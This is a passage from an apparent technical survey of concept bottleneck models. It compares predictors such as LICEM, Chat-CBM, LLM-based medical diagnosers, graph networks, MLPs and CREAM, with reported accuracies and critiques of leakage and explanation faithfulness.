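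Results from the LICEM paper suggest that generated formulas use this freedom. One dataset, Banking-77, contains customers' questions to a bank in 77 categories. De Santis and colleagues used only four concepts, such as "account reference" and "request for help", and in one version a language model answered yes or no for each. Four such answers have 16 combinations, so a fixed predictor that reads nothing else can distinguish at most 16 of the 77 categories. Accuracy in that version was as follows:

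| Predictor | Accuracy on Banking-77 |
|---|---|
| Linear head | 7.88% |
| Decision tree | 8.34% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 88.55% |
| LICEM | 89.29% |

Most of the information about the category must have reached the last two predictors through the generated rules and weights. LICEM's equation for a question still shows exactly how the scores add up, but four concepts that many categories share can't explain why one category scored highest.

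De Santis and colleagues defend LICEM with a test on three other datasets, in which they changed individual concepts and measured how much the predictions moved. LICEM's predictions moved at least as much, on average, as those of a model that predicts directly from embeddings, and more than those of the Deep Concept Reasoner or a linear head. They conclude that LICEM relies more on its concept scores and should suffer less from leakage. The test shows that the concepts affect LICEM's predictions on those datasets, but a model can respond to its concepts and still receive most of its information through the weights.

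Finite rulebooks can also make up for missing concepts. When Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from their addition task, the accuracy of a decision tree fell from 96.73% to 77.63%, while that of their own model fell only from 97.25% to 94.65%. They present this as an advantage, and it is one for accuracy, but it also means that the selector was supplying information about digits for which the model no longer had concepts.

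With a finite list, a reader can at least check whether the selector's choice affected a decision by applying all M formulas to the same concepts, which takes little work if M is small. If they all give the same label, the choice made no difference. Otherwise, the label depended on the selector's choice, and the printed formula is only part of the explanation.

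## Large language models as predictors

A large language model (LLM) can replace the weighted sum or the rule. The system puts the detected concepts into a prompt as ordinary words, and the model outputs a class name. Renaming "black bill" would not change a linear head's scores, but it can change an LLM's prediction, because the LLM's training text included descriptions of birds, other animals and diseases. The LLM may therefore associate an orange-red bill with certain species without training on any labelled photographs.

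### How Chat-CBM chooses a class

He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-CBM*, built such a predictor around language models that they left frozen, meaning that they didn't train them further. It works in five steps:

1. The encoder produces an activation for every concept. Each concept above 0.5 becomes a phrase, such as "wing color: black". If a dataset has no concept labels, CLIP compares the image with a large bank of phrases, and the system keeps the ten best matches.
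2. An ordinary linear head ranks the classes, and the top of its ranking becomes a shortlist. The shortlist has two classes for the bird and animal datasets, CUB and AwA2.
3. The system adds labelled examples of each class on the shortlist to the prompt. Each example gives the concepts detected in another image and that image's correct class.
4. It also adds a description of each class. For the black-footed albatross, this includes a hooked bill, grey underparts and a black eye.
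5. The language model writes a short analysis and then names a class.

The first step loses some information, because activations of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same phrase and concepts below 0.5 don't appear at all. For a white arctic fox, the prompt would contain "pointed ears" and "white fur", and the model would have to infer from the missing phrase that the animal has no brown fur. A person could type the whole fox rule into the prompt, including "but not both", so a language model can receive rules that no linear head can express. However, it isn't guaranteed to apply them correctly every time.

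The main results use LLaMA-3-70B, a model from 2024. The linear head and Chat-CBM use the same encoder:

| Dataset | Linear head | Chat-CBM | True class on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 75.2% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| AwA2 | 92.3% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Blood cells | 98.8% | 98.6% | 100% |

The blood-cell dataset has only five classes, so the shortlist contains all of them. The language model did slightly worse than the linear head on this dataset. On CUB, the language model could choose correctly only when the true species was one of the head's two best guesses. In those cases it was right about 99% of the time, while the head's first guess was right 91% of the time.

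With the same shortlists, a newer language model could therefore gain at most 1 point on CUB and half a point on AwA2. Adding the head's third guess would raise the ceiling on CUB only to 84.8%. The gain from using a language model also depends on the starting model. When He and colleagues replaced the standard CBM with an energy-based one that already reached 80.6% on CUB, the language model added just 1 point.

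On six image collections without concept labels, Chat-CBM did worse than linear heads trained on all the available images. With only two training images per class, it was on average about 7 points more accurate than V2C-CBM and less than 1 point more accurate than LaBo, both of which are linear models.

### What each part of the prompt contributes

He and colleagues also removed the class descriptions from the prompt and measured accuracy again. They ran this test with two smaller models from the Qwen2.5 family, which have 7 and 14 billion parameters:

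| Predictor | CUB | AwA2 | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 75.2% | 92.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no descriptions | 65.5% | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with descriptions | 77.5% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no descriptions | 73.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with descriptions | 80.1% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Without descriptions, both models did worse on CUB than the linear head that produced their shortlist, even with labelled examples and general knowledge of birds. They replaced the head's correct first guesses with wrong ones more often than they corrected its mistakes.

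The descriptions come from the concept labels rather than from a bird guide. For CUB, each description lists the concepts present in more than half of a species' training images. After the majority vote described in the first section, this list is the same as the species' row in the concept table. Each AwA2 description is also the class's row. The language model can therefore do well by comparing the detected concepts with two rows and choosing the closer one, which requires little understanding of the words.

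A short program could make the same comparison by counting mismatches. The experiments compare Chat-CBM with several other CBMs but not with such a program, so it is unclear how much of the gain on CUB depends on the language model. The best evidence that the language model uses outside knowledge is that the 14-billion-parameter model beat the linear head by about 1 point on AwA2 without descriptions. Animals such as seals and dolphins probably appear often in its training text.

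Adding a second example per class raised accuracy more than adding a third. With LLaMA-3-8B and descriptions, accuracy on AwA2 rose from 91.0% with one example per class to 95.7% with two and 96.5% with three. On CUB it rose from 78.4% to 79.7% and 79.8%. None of these tests replaced the class names with neutral labels such as "class A", so they don't measure how much the names themselves contribute.

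### Corrections in plain language

A linear head accepts only new values for the concepts it already has, while a language model also accepts sentences. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the photograph shows a crested auklet, but the encoder has wrongly detected a black eye and a black bill. The shortlist contains the crested auklet and the rhinoceros auklet, and the language model wrongly chooses the rhinoceros auklet. According to its analysis, the two species share many features, but the black eye and bill favor the rhinoceros auklet.

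Any one of three replies from the user changes the answer to crested auklet. The user can say that the eye is white and the bill orange-red, a correction they could also make numerically. They can mention a forward-arching feather on the head, even though the encoder has no concept for it. Or they can tell the model to compare the whole list of concepts with the examples instead of relying on one or two.

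When a tenth of the concepts on CUB were corrected to their true values in simulation, Chat-CBM with LLaMA-3-8B improved from 79.8% to 88.9%, while the linear head improved from 75.3% to 78.5%. With every concept corrected, Chat-CBM reached 99.8% and the linear head reached 97.4%.

On blood cells, corrections lowered the linear head's accuracy from 98.8% to 98.0% but raised Chat-CBM's from 97.6% to 99.9%. He and colleagues attribute the fall to leakage, which would make sense if the head had learned from the encoder's activations. But they also describe the encoder and head as independently trained, which normally means that the head learned from true concept labels and had no leaked information to rely on.

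To test new concepts, the researchers trained the encoder and linear head on 98 of CUB's 112 concepts and then supplied the other 14 as text. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 91.2%. When they trained on only 56 concepts and supplied the other 56, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 80.5%. The second model received many more true concepts but was still less accurate, perhaps because its weaker head left the true species off the shortlist more often.

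In another test, the model received Wikipedia's description of the correct species, with the name replaced by "the bird", and reached 94.5% accuracy. This figure and the 91.2% both exceed 82.5%, the highest accuracy possible with a two-class shortlist, so these tests must have used a longer list or accepted answers from outside it.

Real users would probably help less than these figures suggest. The added concepts came from CUB's species-level labels, so the simulated user never made a mistake. Someone who can pick the right Wikipedia description already knows the species. For the datasets without concept labels, a second language model chose the corrections after seeing the correct class. Five of its corrections raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 72.7% to 96.5%. The experiments show that Chat-CBM can use good advice, but they didn't measure how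 often people would give it.

### Diagnosing from detected concepts

Medicine seems a natural use for language-model predictors, because medical texts already describe how signs relate to diseases. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024) applied them to skin lesions in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*. A network that compares images with text scores each image for concepts such as "irregular border". A threshold turns these scores into words, and a language model uses the words to choose between melanoma (a cancer) and nevus (a harmless mole). The prompt requires the answer to be a letter with no explanation.

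The table gives balanced accuracy on three datasets for two of the five encoders tested. Guessing would score 50%. Mistral-7B is a general language model, and MMed-Llama3-8B is a medical one.

| Encoder | Predictor | PH2 | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpLICD | Linear head | 77.5% | 75.4% | 73.5% |
| ExpLICD | MMed-Llama3-8B | 78.1% | 78.6% | 76.0% |
| ExpLICD | Mistral-7B | 77.4% | 79.1% | 75.5% |
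| MONET | Linear head | 84.1% | 73.1% | 56.0% |
| MONET | MMed-Llama3-8B | 64.3% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| MONET | Mistral-7B | 67.2% | 67.9% | 53.5% |

With ExpLICD, the language models usually did slightly better than the linear head, but the HAM10000 test set has only 200 images, so a difference of 2.5 points is five images. With the other four encoders, the linear head did better in all but one comparison.

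A likely reason is that the linear head was trained on each encoder's output, while the language models rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. If an encoder outputs "irregular border" for most lesions, training can give that concept a small weight. A language model without examples has no information showing that the phrase means little when it comes from this encoder. With MONET's concepts, the medical model identified every melanoma in PH2 but also labelled 71% of the harmless moles as melanoma.

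True concept values improved the results, but the results still depended on the language model. On HAM10000, correcting all of MONET's concepts raised the medical model from 61.0% to 80.0% but Mistral only from 53.5% to 58.0%, leaving a 22-point gap between two models given the same concepts.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised the best result with ExpLICD on PH2 to 85.1%. The system chooses training images that resemble the new image and includes their diagnoses. This weakens the bottleneck, because information about the image can reach the diagnosis through the choice of examples. If most of the similar images are melanomas, the language model can answer "melanoma" whatever the concepts are.

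Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2025), in *CBVLM*, use a single model that accepts both images and text. It first answers a separate question about whether each concept is present. It then receives the resulting list and chooses a diagnosis, again with the help of similar labelled images. The researchers tried twelve such models with up to four examples and reported the best combination for each dataset:

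| Dataset | Standard CBM | CBVLM | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (melanoma) | 74.0% | 85.4% | 83.2% |
| SkinCon (malignant skin disease) | 50.0% | 85.6% | 80.3% |
| CORDA (COVID-19 x-rays) | 70.8% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| DDR (diabetic eye disease, five grades) | 23.6% | 66.7% | 39.1% |

These figures, also balanced accuracies, favour CBVLM in two ways. Selecting the best of many combinations tends to inflate the result, and two of the standard CBMs are very weak baselines. The SkinCon baseline did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the DDR baseline did only slightly better than the 20% expected there. CLAT, another concept-based model, scored 78.9% on DDR, well above CBVLM.

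CBVLM also isn't a strict bottleneck, because the model still receives the image when it makes the diagnosis. On Derm7pt, it detected concepts less accurately than the standard CBM (70.2% versus 75.7%), but its diagnoses were 11 points more accurate. Better use of the concepts could explain part of that difference, but the image and the similar cases probably explain much of it. Asking for the concepts first did improve diagnoses made without examples, so the concepts appear to have some influence on the diagnosis.

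### Whether the written analysis explains the choice

Chat-CBM's written analysis looks like an explanation of its decision, and readers can easily follow it. Whether it is faithful to the computation that produced the class is a separate matter. Let m be the prompt, a the analysis and y the class. The model first generates a from m, then generates y from both m and a. The analysis would contain everything that determined the answer only if

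p(y | m, a) = p(y | a),

so that the prompt had no further influence once the analysis was written. Nothing in the design enforces this. The model could write a sensible comparison of beaks and then choose the first class on the shortlist, which may simply be the linear head's favourite.

The problem is easiest to see in models that read images. In *Relational Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026) point out that such a model can still see the image when it gives its answer, so it can ignore the reasoning it has just written. They cite earlier work by Yamaguchi and colleagues in which the models' answers often drew on the image rather than on the written reasoning. Chat-CBM's language model never receives the image, so it can't bypass its written analysis in this way. But the concepts, examples and shortlist in its prompt can still affect the class it predicts without appearing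 in the analysis.

He and colleagues changed the concepts and showed that the predicted class depends on them. Their results don't show whether it also depends on the reasons given in the analysis. One way to test this would be to keep the prompt fixed, edit the analysis so that it favours the other species, and see whether the answer changes.

Some systems produce the explanation only after the decision. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), a classifier first estimates the probability of cancer. A separate reasoning model then writes an explanation from that probability, the predicted concepts and the relevant clinical guideline. This explanation may help a doctor compare the prediction with the guideline, but it can't describe how the classifier reached its estimate, because the reasoning model received only the classifier's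 outputs.

Yamaguchi and Nishida try to make the stated reasons count by removing the image before the answer. Their model first lists relations it finds in the image, such as "a cat stands on a moss-covered branch", and gives each an importance score between 0 and 1. It then predicts the answer separately from each relation r_k and combines the predictions:

p(y) ∝ Π_k p(y | r_k, q)^(w_k).

Here q is the question, and the weights w_k come from applying softmax to the importance scores. The formula applies to one piece of the answer at a time, but a choice between two birds shows how it works. Suppose one relation gives the crested auklet a probability of 0.8 and has an importance of 0.9, while another gives it 0.3 and has an importance of 0.1. Softmax turns the importance scores into weights of 0.69 and 0.31, so the first relation counts only about twice as much as the second, even though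 its score is nine times higher. The combined probability for the crested auklet is about 67%.

A reader can check more with this method than with free text, because deleting a relation and recomputing the product shows how much that relation mattered. But the reader still can't see how the language model calculates each p(y | r_k, q). The model also writes the relations with the question in its input, so it could choose an answer first and then list relations that support it. The formula even allows a relation that only restates the answer, such as "the bird is a crested auklet".

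Yamaguchi and Nishida tested newer models than those in the Chat-CBM experiments. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the relations received an average quality rating of 3.51 out of 5 on a set of questions about images, compared with 1.65 for a version of the method that lists separate concepts. Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 gave similar results. These ratings suggest that relations are better evidence than separate concepts for answering such questions, but the relations may still have little influence on the answer.

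### Wording, order and sampling

A linear head always gives the same score for the same activations, but Chat-CBM may give different answers because it samples each token from the ten most likely candidates. The formula in He and colleagues' paper selects the most probable class, but their evaluation samples an answer this way and looks for the class name in it.

Accuracy on CUB varied by only about half a percentage point over five runs, but individual answers may vary more. If the answers for 3% of the birds changed from right to wrong between two runs and the answers for another 3% changed from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same. Always choosing the most likely next token would remove the randomness that comes from sampling, but it wouldn't make the calculation easier to read.

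Small changes to the prompt can also affect predictions. Listing each labelled example's own candidate classes lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on AwA2 from 87.1% to 81.7%, but that of the 14-billion-parameter model only from 95.1% to 94.5%. In the auklet example, when the user asked the model to compare whole lists, the detected concepts stayed the same, but the model wrote a new analysis and chose the other species. Both analyses sound reasonable, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the same concepts could support the other species.

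Unlike a weighted sum, a language model may also respond differently when its inputs are reordered, because it reads them in sequence. This applies to the concepts, the examples and the shortlist. The auklet prompt's 18 concepts alone can appear in about 6 × 10^15 orders, so a reader can check whether the answer holds for a few orders but not for all of them.

In the CBVLM tests, Patrício and colleagues found that some models described the image instead of choosing one of the options. This happened most often with SkinGPT-4, which was trained on very specific prompts. They searched each reply for an option letter, used a second language model to interpret replies without one, and counted any that were still unclear as unknown.

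### Distilling the reasoning into a graph

A designer can avoid many of these problems by using the language model only during training. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) uses a large model to teach a much smaller one to classify texts. The small model has a separate predictor for each intermediate concept, and fixed links show which concepts feed into others. For a restaurant review, it might rate the food and the service, combine those ratings into an overall impression, and then label the review positive or negative.

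The teacher, LLaMA-3-70B, first lists 30 to 100 yes-or-no concepts that a careful person would check, and names the earlier concepts each one depends on. The method removes near-duplicates, then has the teacher label a sample of texts. It drops concepts whose labels look almost random, as well as links between concepts that add little information once the text is known. This removed 28% to 40% of the remaining proposed links, depending on the dataset. The final graphs have 5 to 19 nodes.

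Each node is a small neural network. It reads a numerical summary of the text, h₀, together with the outputs of the nodes that feed into it:

h_j = f_j(h₀, outputs of the parents of j).

Because every node has its own output, the method can trace a mistake to a particular step. It corrects a node's parents and runs the graph again, then corrects the node as well and measures how much this second correction reduces the error in the final label. If correcting "service" raises the probability of the right label from 0.55 to 0.85, the error, measured as −ln p, falls from 0.60 to 0.16, and the service node scores 0.44 for that review. The method averages each node's scores over the labelled texts and retrains only the nodes with the highest averages.

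Yu and Zhao compared the graph with a flat CBM, which has the same kind of concepts but no links between them, and with an ordinary network. They limited the teacher's output to half the text needed to label the whole training set. Accuracy on four of their eight datasets was as follows:

| Task | Ordinary network | Flat CBM | Graph | Graph without targeted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 63.2% | 65.7% | 68.4% | 64.9% |
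| Stance towards a topic (SemEval) | 41.8% | 44.3% | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC-III) | 84.0% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 85.0% |
| Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | 94.0% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 94.1% |

The graph was the most accurate on all eight datasets, and labelling texts with it takes roughly 100,000 to a million times less computation than with the teacher. Without targeted retraining, though, it did worse than the flat CBM on every dataset, so the links between concepts don't explain the gain by themselves. Yu and Zhao prove that the links help a model predict the concepts and the label together when the concepts depend on one another, but they note that the proof doesn't cover accuracy on the label alone.

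The graph only partly answers the objection about unfaithful reasoning. Its structure is fixed, it involves no random text generation, and a reader can inspect every intermediate answer. But the graph comes from the teacher's account of what a person should check, and Yu and Zhao don't test whether the teacher itself decides that way. The prompt for labelling texts also asks for the final label before the concept values, so a teacher that has already written "negative" may be more likely to mark the service as bad.

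The small model's label can also depend on wording that no concept describes, because every node, including the one that predicts the label, receives the summary of the text. A reader can check for this by changing the intermediate answers by hand. If the model still labels a review negative after someone sets the food, the service and the overall impression to good, the decision must come largely from the text itself.

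## Multilayer perceptrons and graph networks

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a layer of hidden units between the concepts and the class scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the concepts, as a linear head does, and then applies a nonlinear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the network learn relations that no weighted sum can express, without a designer choosing gates or formulas in advance, but the hidden units, unlike the concepts, have no names.

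### The fox rule with two hidden units

With e for pointed ears, w for white fur and b for brown fur, the following network computes the arctic fox rule:

h₁ = ReLU(2e + w + b − 2)

h₂ = ReLU(2e + w + b − 3)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

It predicts "arctic fox" if the score is above 0.5.

| Animal | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears, neither colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointed ears, white only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
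| Pointed ears, brown only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed ears, both colours | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No pointed ears, any colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One hidden unit would not be enough, because the score could only rise or only fall as the unit's weighted sum grew. The network would therefore be equivalent to a weighted sum with a cut-off.

A reader who opens this model finds correct outputs, eleven numbers and two unnamed units. In such a small network, it is possible to work out what the units do. Among animals with pointed ears, h₁ counts the colours and h₂ detects when both are present. But training could just as well have produced a different pair:

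h₁ = ReLU(e + w − b − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(e − w + b − 1)

score = h₁ + h₂

Here h₁ responds only to white foxes and h₂ only to brown ones. This "two-coat" network and the "counting" network above both classify all eight rows correctly, but their outputs can differ on soft activations. For an animal with e = 0.9, w = 0.6 and b = 0.45, the counting network gives 0.85 and the two-coat network gives 0.05. Knowing that a network has learned the fox rule therefore isn't enough to predict how it will classify a blurry photograph.

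### Why an MLP can fit any relation

When concepts are hard (0 or 1), an MLP can use one hidden ReLU unit for each row of the truth table where the answer is yes. The unit adds the concepts present in that row, subtracts the absent ones, and then subtracts one less than the number of concepts present. It outputs 1 for its own row and 0 for every other, so the sum of these units reproduces any truth table. This can take as many as 2^K units for K concepts, but some rules need far fewer. Parity over 20 concepts is extremely long in disjunctive normal form but takes only 20 ReLU units. Each unit receives the number of concepts present and adds one bend to a score that zigzags between 0 and 1 as that number rises.

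A sum of enough cosine waves can approximate any continuous function of soft concepts, and each wave depends on a single weighted sum of the concepts. A chain of short straight lines can follow a cosine as closely as desired, with one ReLU unit per bend. One hidden layer is therefore enough if it is wide enough, though this doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

The same flexibility means that a concept has no fixed effect. A small increase δ in concept j changes the score by

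δ · Σ_m v_m · u_mj,

where the sum covers only the hidden units m that are above zero, u_mj is the weight from the concept to the unit, and v_m is the unit's weight in the score. Any of the other concepts can help determine which units are above zero. In the counting network, more white fur raises the score if only h₁ is active, lowers it if both units are active, and changes nothing if neither is.

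### Visible concepts, hidden reasoning

The best argument for an MLP predictor is that many benefits of a concept bottleneck don't require a readable predictor. People can still see and correct the detected concepts, and correcting them improved the knee x-ray model from the first section, which used an MLP predictor. An MLP also learns interactions that nobody specified, whereas the designer of a logic layer or a mixture has to decide which gates or how many formulas to allow.

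The main objection to MLPs is that a user can see which concepts the model found but not how it used them. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, write that with an MLP "the interpretability between concept and task predictions is lost". Knab and colleagues likewise describe MLPs as improving performance but reducing interpretability. If the two-coat network labels the animal above "other animal", a user who sees only the three activations can't tell whether the ears, the brown fur or the combination led to that label, or predict which correction would change it.

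An MLP can also exploit leakage in ways that are hard to notice. For a concept with activation c, the expression

ReLU(100c − 40) − 2 · ReLU(100c − 41) + ReLU(100c − 42)

equals 1 at c = 0.41 and 0 everywhere outside the range from 0.40 to 0.42. In joint training, the encoder could learn to give "white fur" a value of 0.41 as a code for one particular species, while a reader would see only weak evidence of white fur. Such codes are harder to exploit with a linear head, because each of its scores can only rise or only fall as c increases. Rounding the activations to 0 or 1 removes the code altogether.

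### What attribution methods recover

Attribution methods give each concept a score for its contribution to a decision. The scores are easier to interpret here than in an ordinary image network because the inputs are named concepts instead of pixels.

The simplest method uses the formula for small changes. For a white fox with e = 0.9, w = 0.8 and b = 0.1, only h₁ is active in the counting network, so near this point the network is exactly the linear head 2e + w + b − 2. The score is 0.7, and a reader can list every contribution to it. However, brown fur has a weight of +1, as if it were evidence for an arctic fox. Raising b to 0.4 increases the score to 1.0, but beyond that h₂ becomes active and the score falls, reaching 0.4 when b is 1, where the network no longer classifies the animal as an arctic fox. The weights are correct for small changes but misleading about the change a user would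 actually make, which is to switch brown fur from absent to present.

Shapley values take larger changes into account. They start from a baseline, switch the concepts one by one to the values of the animal in question, and average each concept's effect over all possible orders. The results add up to the difference between the animal's score and the baseline's. For a white fox with hard concepts, both fox networks give these values:

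| Baseline | Pointed ears | White fur | No brown fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts present | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pointed ears and both colours | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average over all eight rows | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

All three rows are correct, but they use different baselines. The baseline in the second row is an animal with both colours, which isn't a fox, so only the missing brown fur counts as a reason for classifying this animal as one. A user who sees a list without its baseline can easily misread it.

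Shapley values don't predict the effects of interventions either. In the last row, white fur contributes only 0.21, yet removing it alone would lower the score from 1 to 0. For an animal with pointed ears and both colours, white fur contributes −0.21. A reader could reconstruct the rule from the values for all eight rows, but couldn't collect values for every combination of 112 concepts. Exact values also become harder to compute as the number of concepts grows.

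### When concepts belong to objects

Some decisions need more than a list of concepts for the whole image. Suppose two photographs each show a white fox, a brown fox, some snow and a brown rock. In one, the white fox stands on the snow and the brown fox on the rock. In the other, they have swapped places. The task is to say whether any fox stands out against the ground. Both photographs have the same list of concepts, so no predictor that takes only this list as input can tell them apart.

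A graph network can, because it keeps separate concepts for each object and links the objects by their relations. On this scene, it could work as follows:

1. The snow and the rock each send their colour activations to the fox standing on them.
2. Each fox combines this message with its own colours. If w and b are the fox's activations for white and brown, and w′ and b′ are the ground's, the mismatch could be w · b′ + b · w′.
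3. The network takes the largest mismatch in the scene as its score.

A white fox with activations of 0.9 for white and 0.1 for brown gets a mismatch of 0.74 on a rock with activations of 0.2 and 0.8. On snow with activations of 0.9 and 0.1, it gets 0.18. Real graph networks usually learn the combination in the second step and can repeat the exchange to pass information across several links.

A designer could instead number the objects and add concepts such as "object 1 stands on object 3" to a flat list. But with n objects, each such relation needs n(n − 1) entries, and a trained model has no inputs for an extra object.

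The relational CBMs of Barbiero and colleagues avoid this by reusing one small predictor f for different objects. In the simplest case, the score for an object v is

y(v) = max over u of f(concepts of v, concepts of u, relations between them).

The maximum means that the label holds if f holds for at least one other object u. The predictor f can be linear, an MLP, or a rule generated by the Deep Concept Reasoner.

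Barbiero and colleagues tested these versions on two small tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, the model sees photographs of two hands and predicts whether a player wins, loses or draws. In the Tower of Hanoi task, it predicts whether each disk is well placed, meaning that any disk below it is larger and any disk above it is smaller. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. Guessing scores about 50.

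| Predictor | Rock-paper-scissors | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one object at a time | 54.7 | 51.0 |
| MLP, one object at a time | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Flat list of all objects' concepts | 50.7 | 82.9 |
| Relational, linear | 51.0 | 100.0 |
| Relational, MLP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relational, generated rules | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The models in the first two rows had to fail because one hand doesn't determine who won. The relational linear model fails at rock-paper-scissors for a different reason, which also applies to the fox rule. A weighted sum gives each player's sign a fixed number of points. The three winning pairs together use each player's three signs once, and so do the three draws, so the two groups have the same total score. The wins therefore can't all score above a cut-off while the draws all score at or below it.

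In another test, the researchers added noise that made the encoders mispredict about half of the concepts, then corrected the mispredictions. On rock-paper-scissors, the relational MLP improved from 51.4 to 82.0, while the relational linear model stayed near 50. The version with generated rules reached 100, but the researchers also corrected its rules. A person can't repair an MLP this way because it has no readable rules.

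Mistakes are also much easier to find in readable rules than in an MLP. For example, one of the printed rules for the Tower of Hanoi requires a disk to be both larger and smaller than another, which is impossible.

Relational predictors also worked with more objects than they had seen in training. When Barbiero and colleagues trained them on towers of three disks and tested them on seven, the score fell from about 100 to about 85, whereas the flat model failed with just four. On PubMed, a network of scientific papers that cite one another, the generated rules classified 75.9% of papers correctly, against 75.4% for the relational MLP and 64.5% for the linear version. But the designer has to specify which objects and relations f may combine, and the method scales poorly to very large domains.

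### Linking the concepts of one image

A graph can also link the concepts themselves. Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, learn which concepts in a dataset are related and use the same links for every image. Before the model predicts a label, it updates the list of activations c in three rounds:

c_new = σ(Â · c).

Here Â is a table of link strengths, scaled so that well-connected concepts don't dominate, and σ is a non-linear function. An MLP then computes the class scores from the updated activations.

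Suppose "black wings" has an activation of 0.9, "black back" has 0.1, and the only link is between these two, with a strength of 0.5. After scaling, each concept keeps two thirds of its own value and receives one third of its neighbour's. Ignoring σ, one round changes the activations to 0.63 and 0.37. If a user corrects "black back" to 1, the updated value for "black wings" rises from 0.63 to 0.93.

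Xu and colleagues see this spreading as an advantage, because one correction can help with several related mistakes. In their tests, accuracy also fell less when linked concepts were hidden or distorted than when isolated ones were. But the MLP no longer receives the encoder's original activations. For example, if a bird has black wings and a white back, the link pulls two correct activations towards each other.

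With concept labels, the graph raised accuracy from 78.5% to 80.0% on CUB and from 95.2% to 95.3% on AwA2. Concept prediction became slightly worse, with the ROC-AUC on CUB falling from 70.4 to 68.3. The largest improvement came on a set of flower photographs without concept labels, where accuracy rose from 79.0% to 89.3%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from modelling real relations between concepts. Xu and colleagues argue that extra capacity isn't the main reason, because the graph adds only about K² parameters for K concepts. But they used 370 concepts on CUB without concept labels, which makes K² 136,900. That is nearly twice the 74,000 weights in a linear head for 200 species, and each of the three rounds has its own table. To find what causes the improvement, they vary the graph and the additional training losses, but they don't test the MLP separately.

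The learned links are also hard to interpret as facts about birds. One connects "a loud, harsh cry" with "a raucous call", which mean almost the same thing and can't be seen in a photograph. A graph of 50 concept pairs suggested by ChatGPT gave 77.7% accuracy on CUB, compared with 77.1% for the learned graph.

The intervention results without concept labels need similar caution. To simulate a correction, Xu and colleagues shifted a misclassified image's activations towards the average activations of correctly classified images from its true class. A real user could do this only if they already knew the image's true class.

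Despite its similar name, the Relational Bottleneck Model of Yamaguchi and Nishida contains no graph network. The previous section described how it multiplies a language model's predictions from separate relations. In logarithms, this product is a sum:

log p(y) = Σ_k w_k · log p(y | r_k, q) + constant.

Each relation r_k therefore adds its own term, much as each concept does in an additive model. "The white fox stands on the rock" may show by itself that a fox stands out. But showing that Ann is Carl's grandmother requires both "Ann is Bob's mother" and "Bob is Carl's father", and no term receives both. The language model would have to state the grandmother relation when it writes the list.

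### Letting the designer choose the connections

A designer can also keep the neural network but decide which concepts may influence which classes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this with a design called CREAM. The designer draws a graph of permitted links among concepts and from concepts to classes. CREAM then multiplies the weights in each layer by a table of zeros and ones, which removes every concept-to-class path that the graph doesn't allow.

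One of their tests uses Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". In the graph, "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" depend only on "tops", and "sandal", "sneaker" and "ankle boot" depend only on "shoes". A predictor therefore can't separate the three classes in either group, even when every concept is correct. It can get one class right in each group, plus the four remaining classes, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%.

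| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 60.0% |
| Standard CBM | 91.2% |
| CREAM, restricting only links among concepts | 67.6% |
| CREAM, also restricting links from concepts to classes | 57.1% |
| The same, with a side channel | 92.4% |

The standard CBM exceeds the limit by 31 points, which is strong evidence of leakage. The restricted model stays below the limit because a clue about T-shirts hidden in the activation for "shoes" can't reach the T-shirt score. Kalampalikis and colleagues call the restricted model leakage-free, but they measure leakage only as accuracy above the limit. The activation for "tops" could still carry some information about the type of garment.

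The graph shows which concepts can't affect a class. If there is no path from "shoes" to "T-shirt", correcting "shoes" will never change the T-shirt score. Users can also see which concepts are worth correcting, since only six of the eight link directly to a class.

A link that is present reveals much less, because it shows only that a concept may affect a class, not in which direction, how strongly or in combination with which other concepts. The graph allows every possible rule over the linked concepts. With hard concepts, that is 4 rules for "T-shirt" and 256 for an arctic fox with three linked concepts. The two fox networks from the start of this section have the same graph. Kalampalikis and colleagues usually use a single layer for the step to the classes, so a reader can find the missing details in its weights. If that step has hidden layers, its weights are as hard to interpret as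 those of any MLP.

The graph also helps only if the designer knows which links to leave out. For CUB, Kalampalikis and colleagues connected all 112 concepts to all 200 species, so the graph excludes no links between concepts and species.

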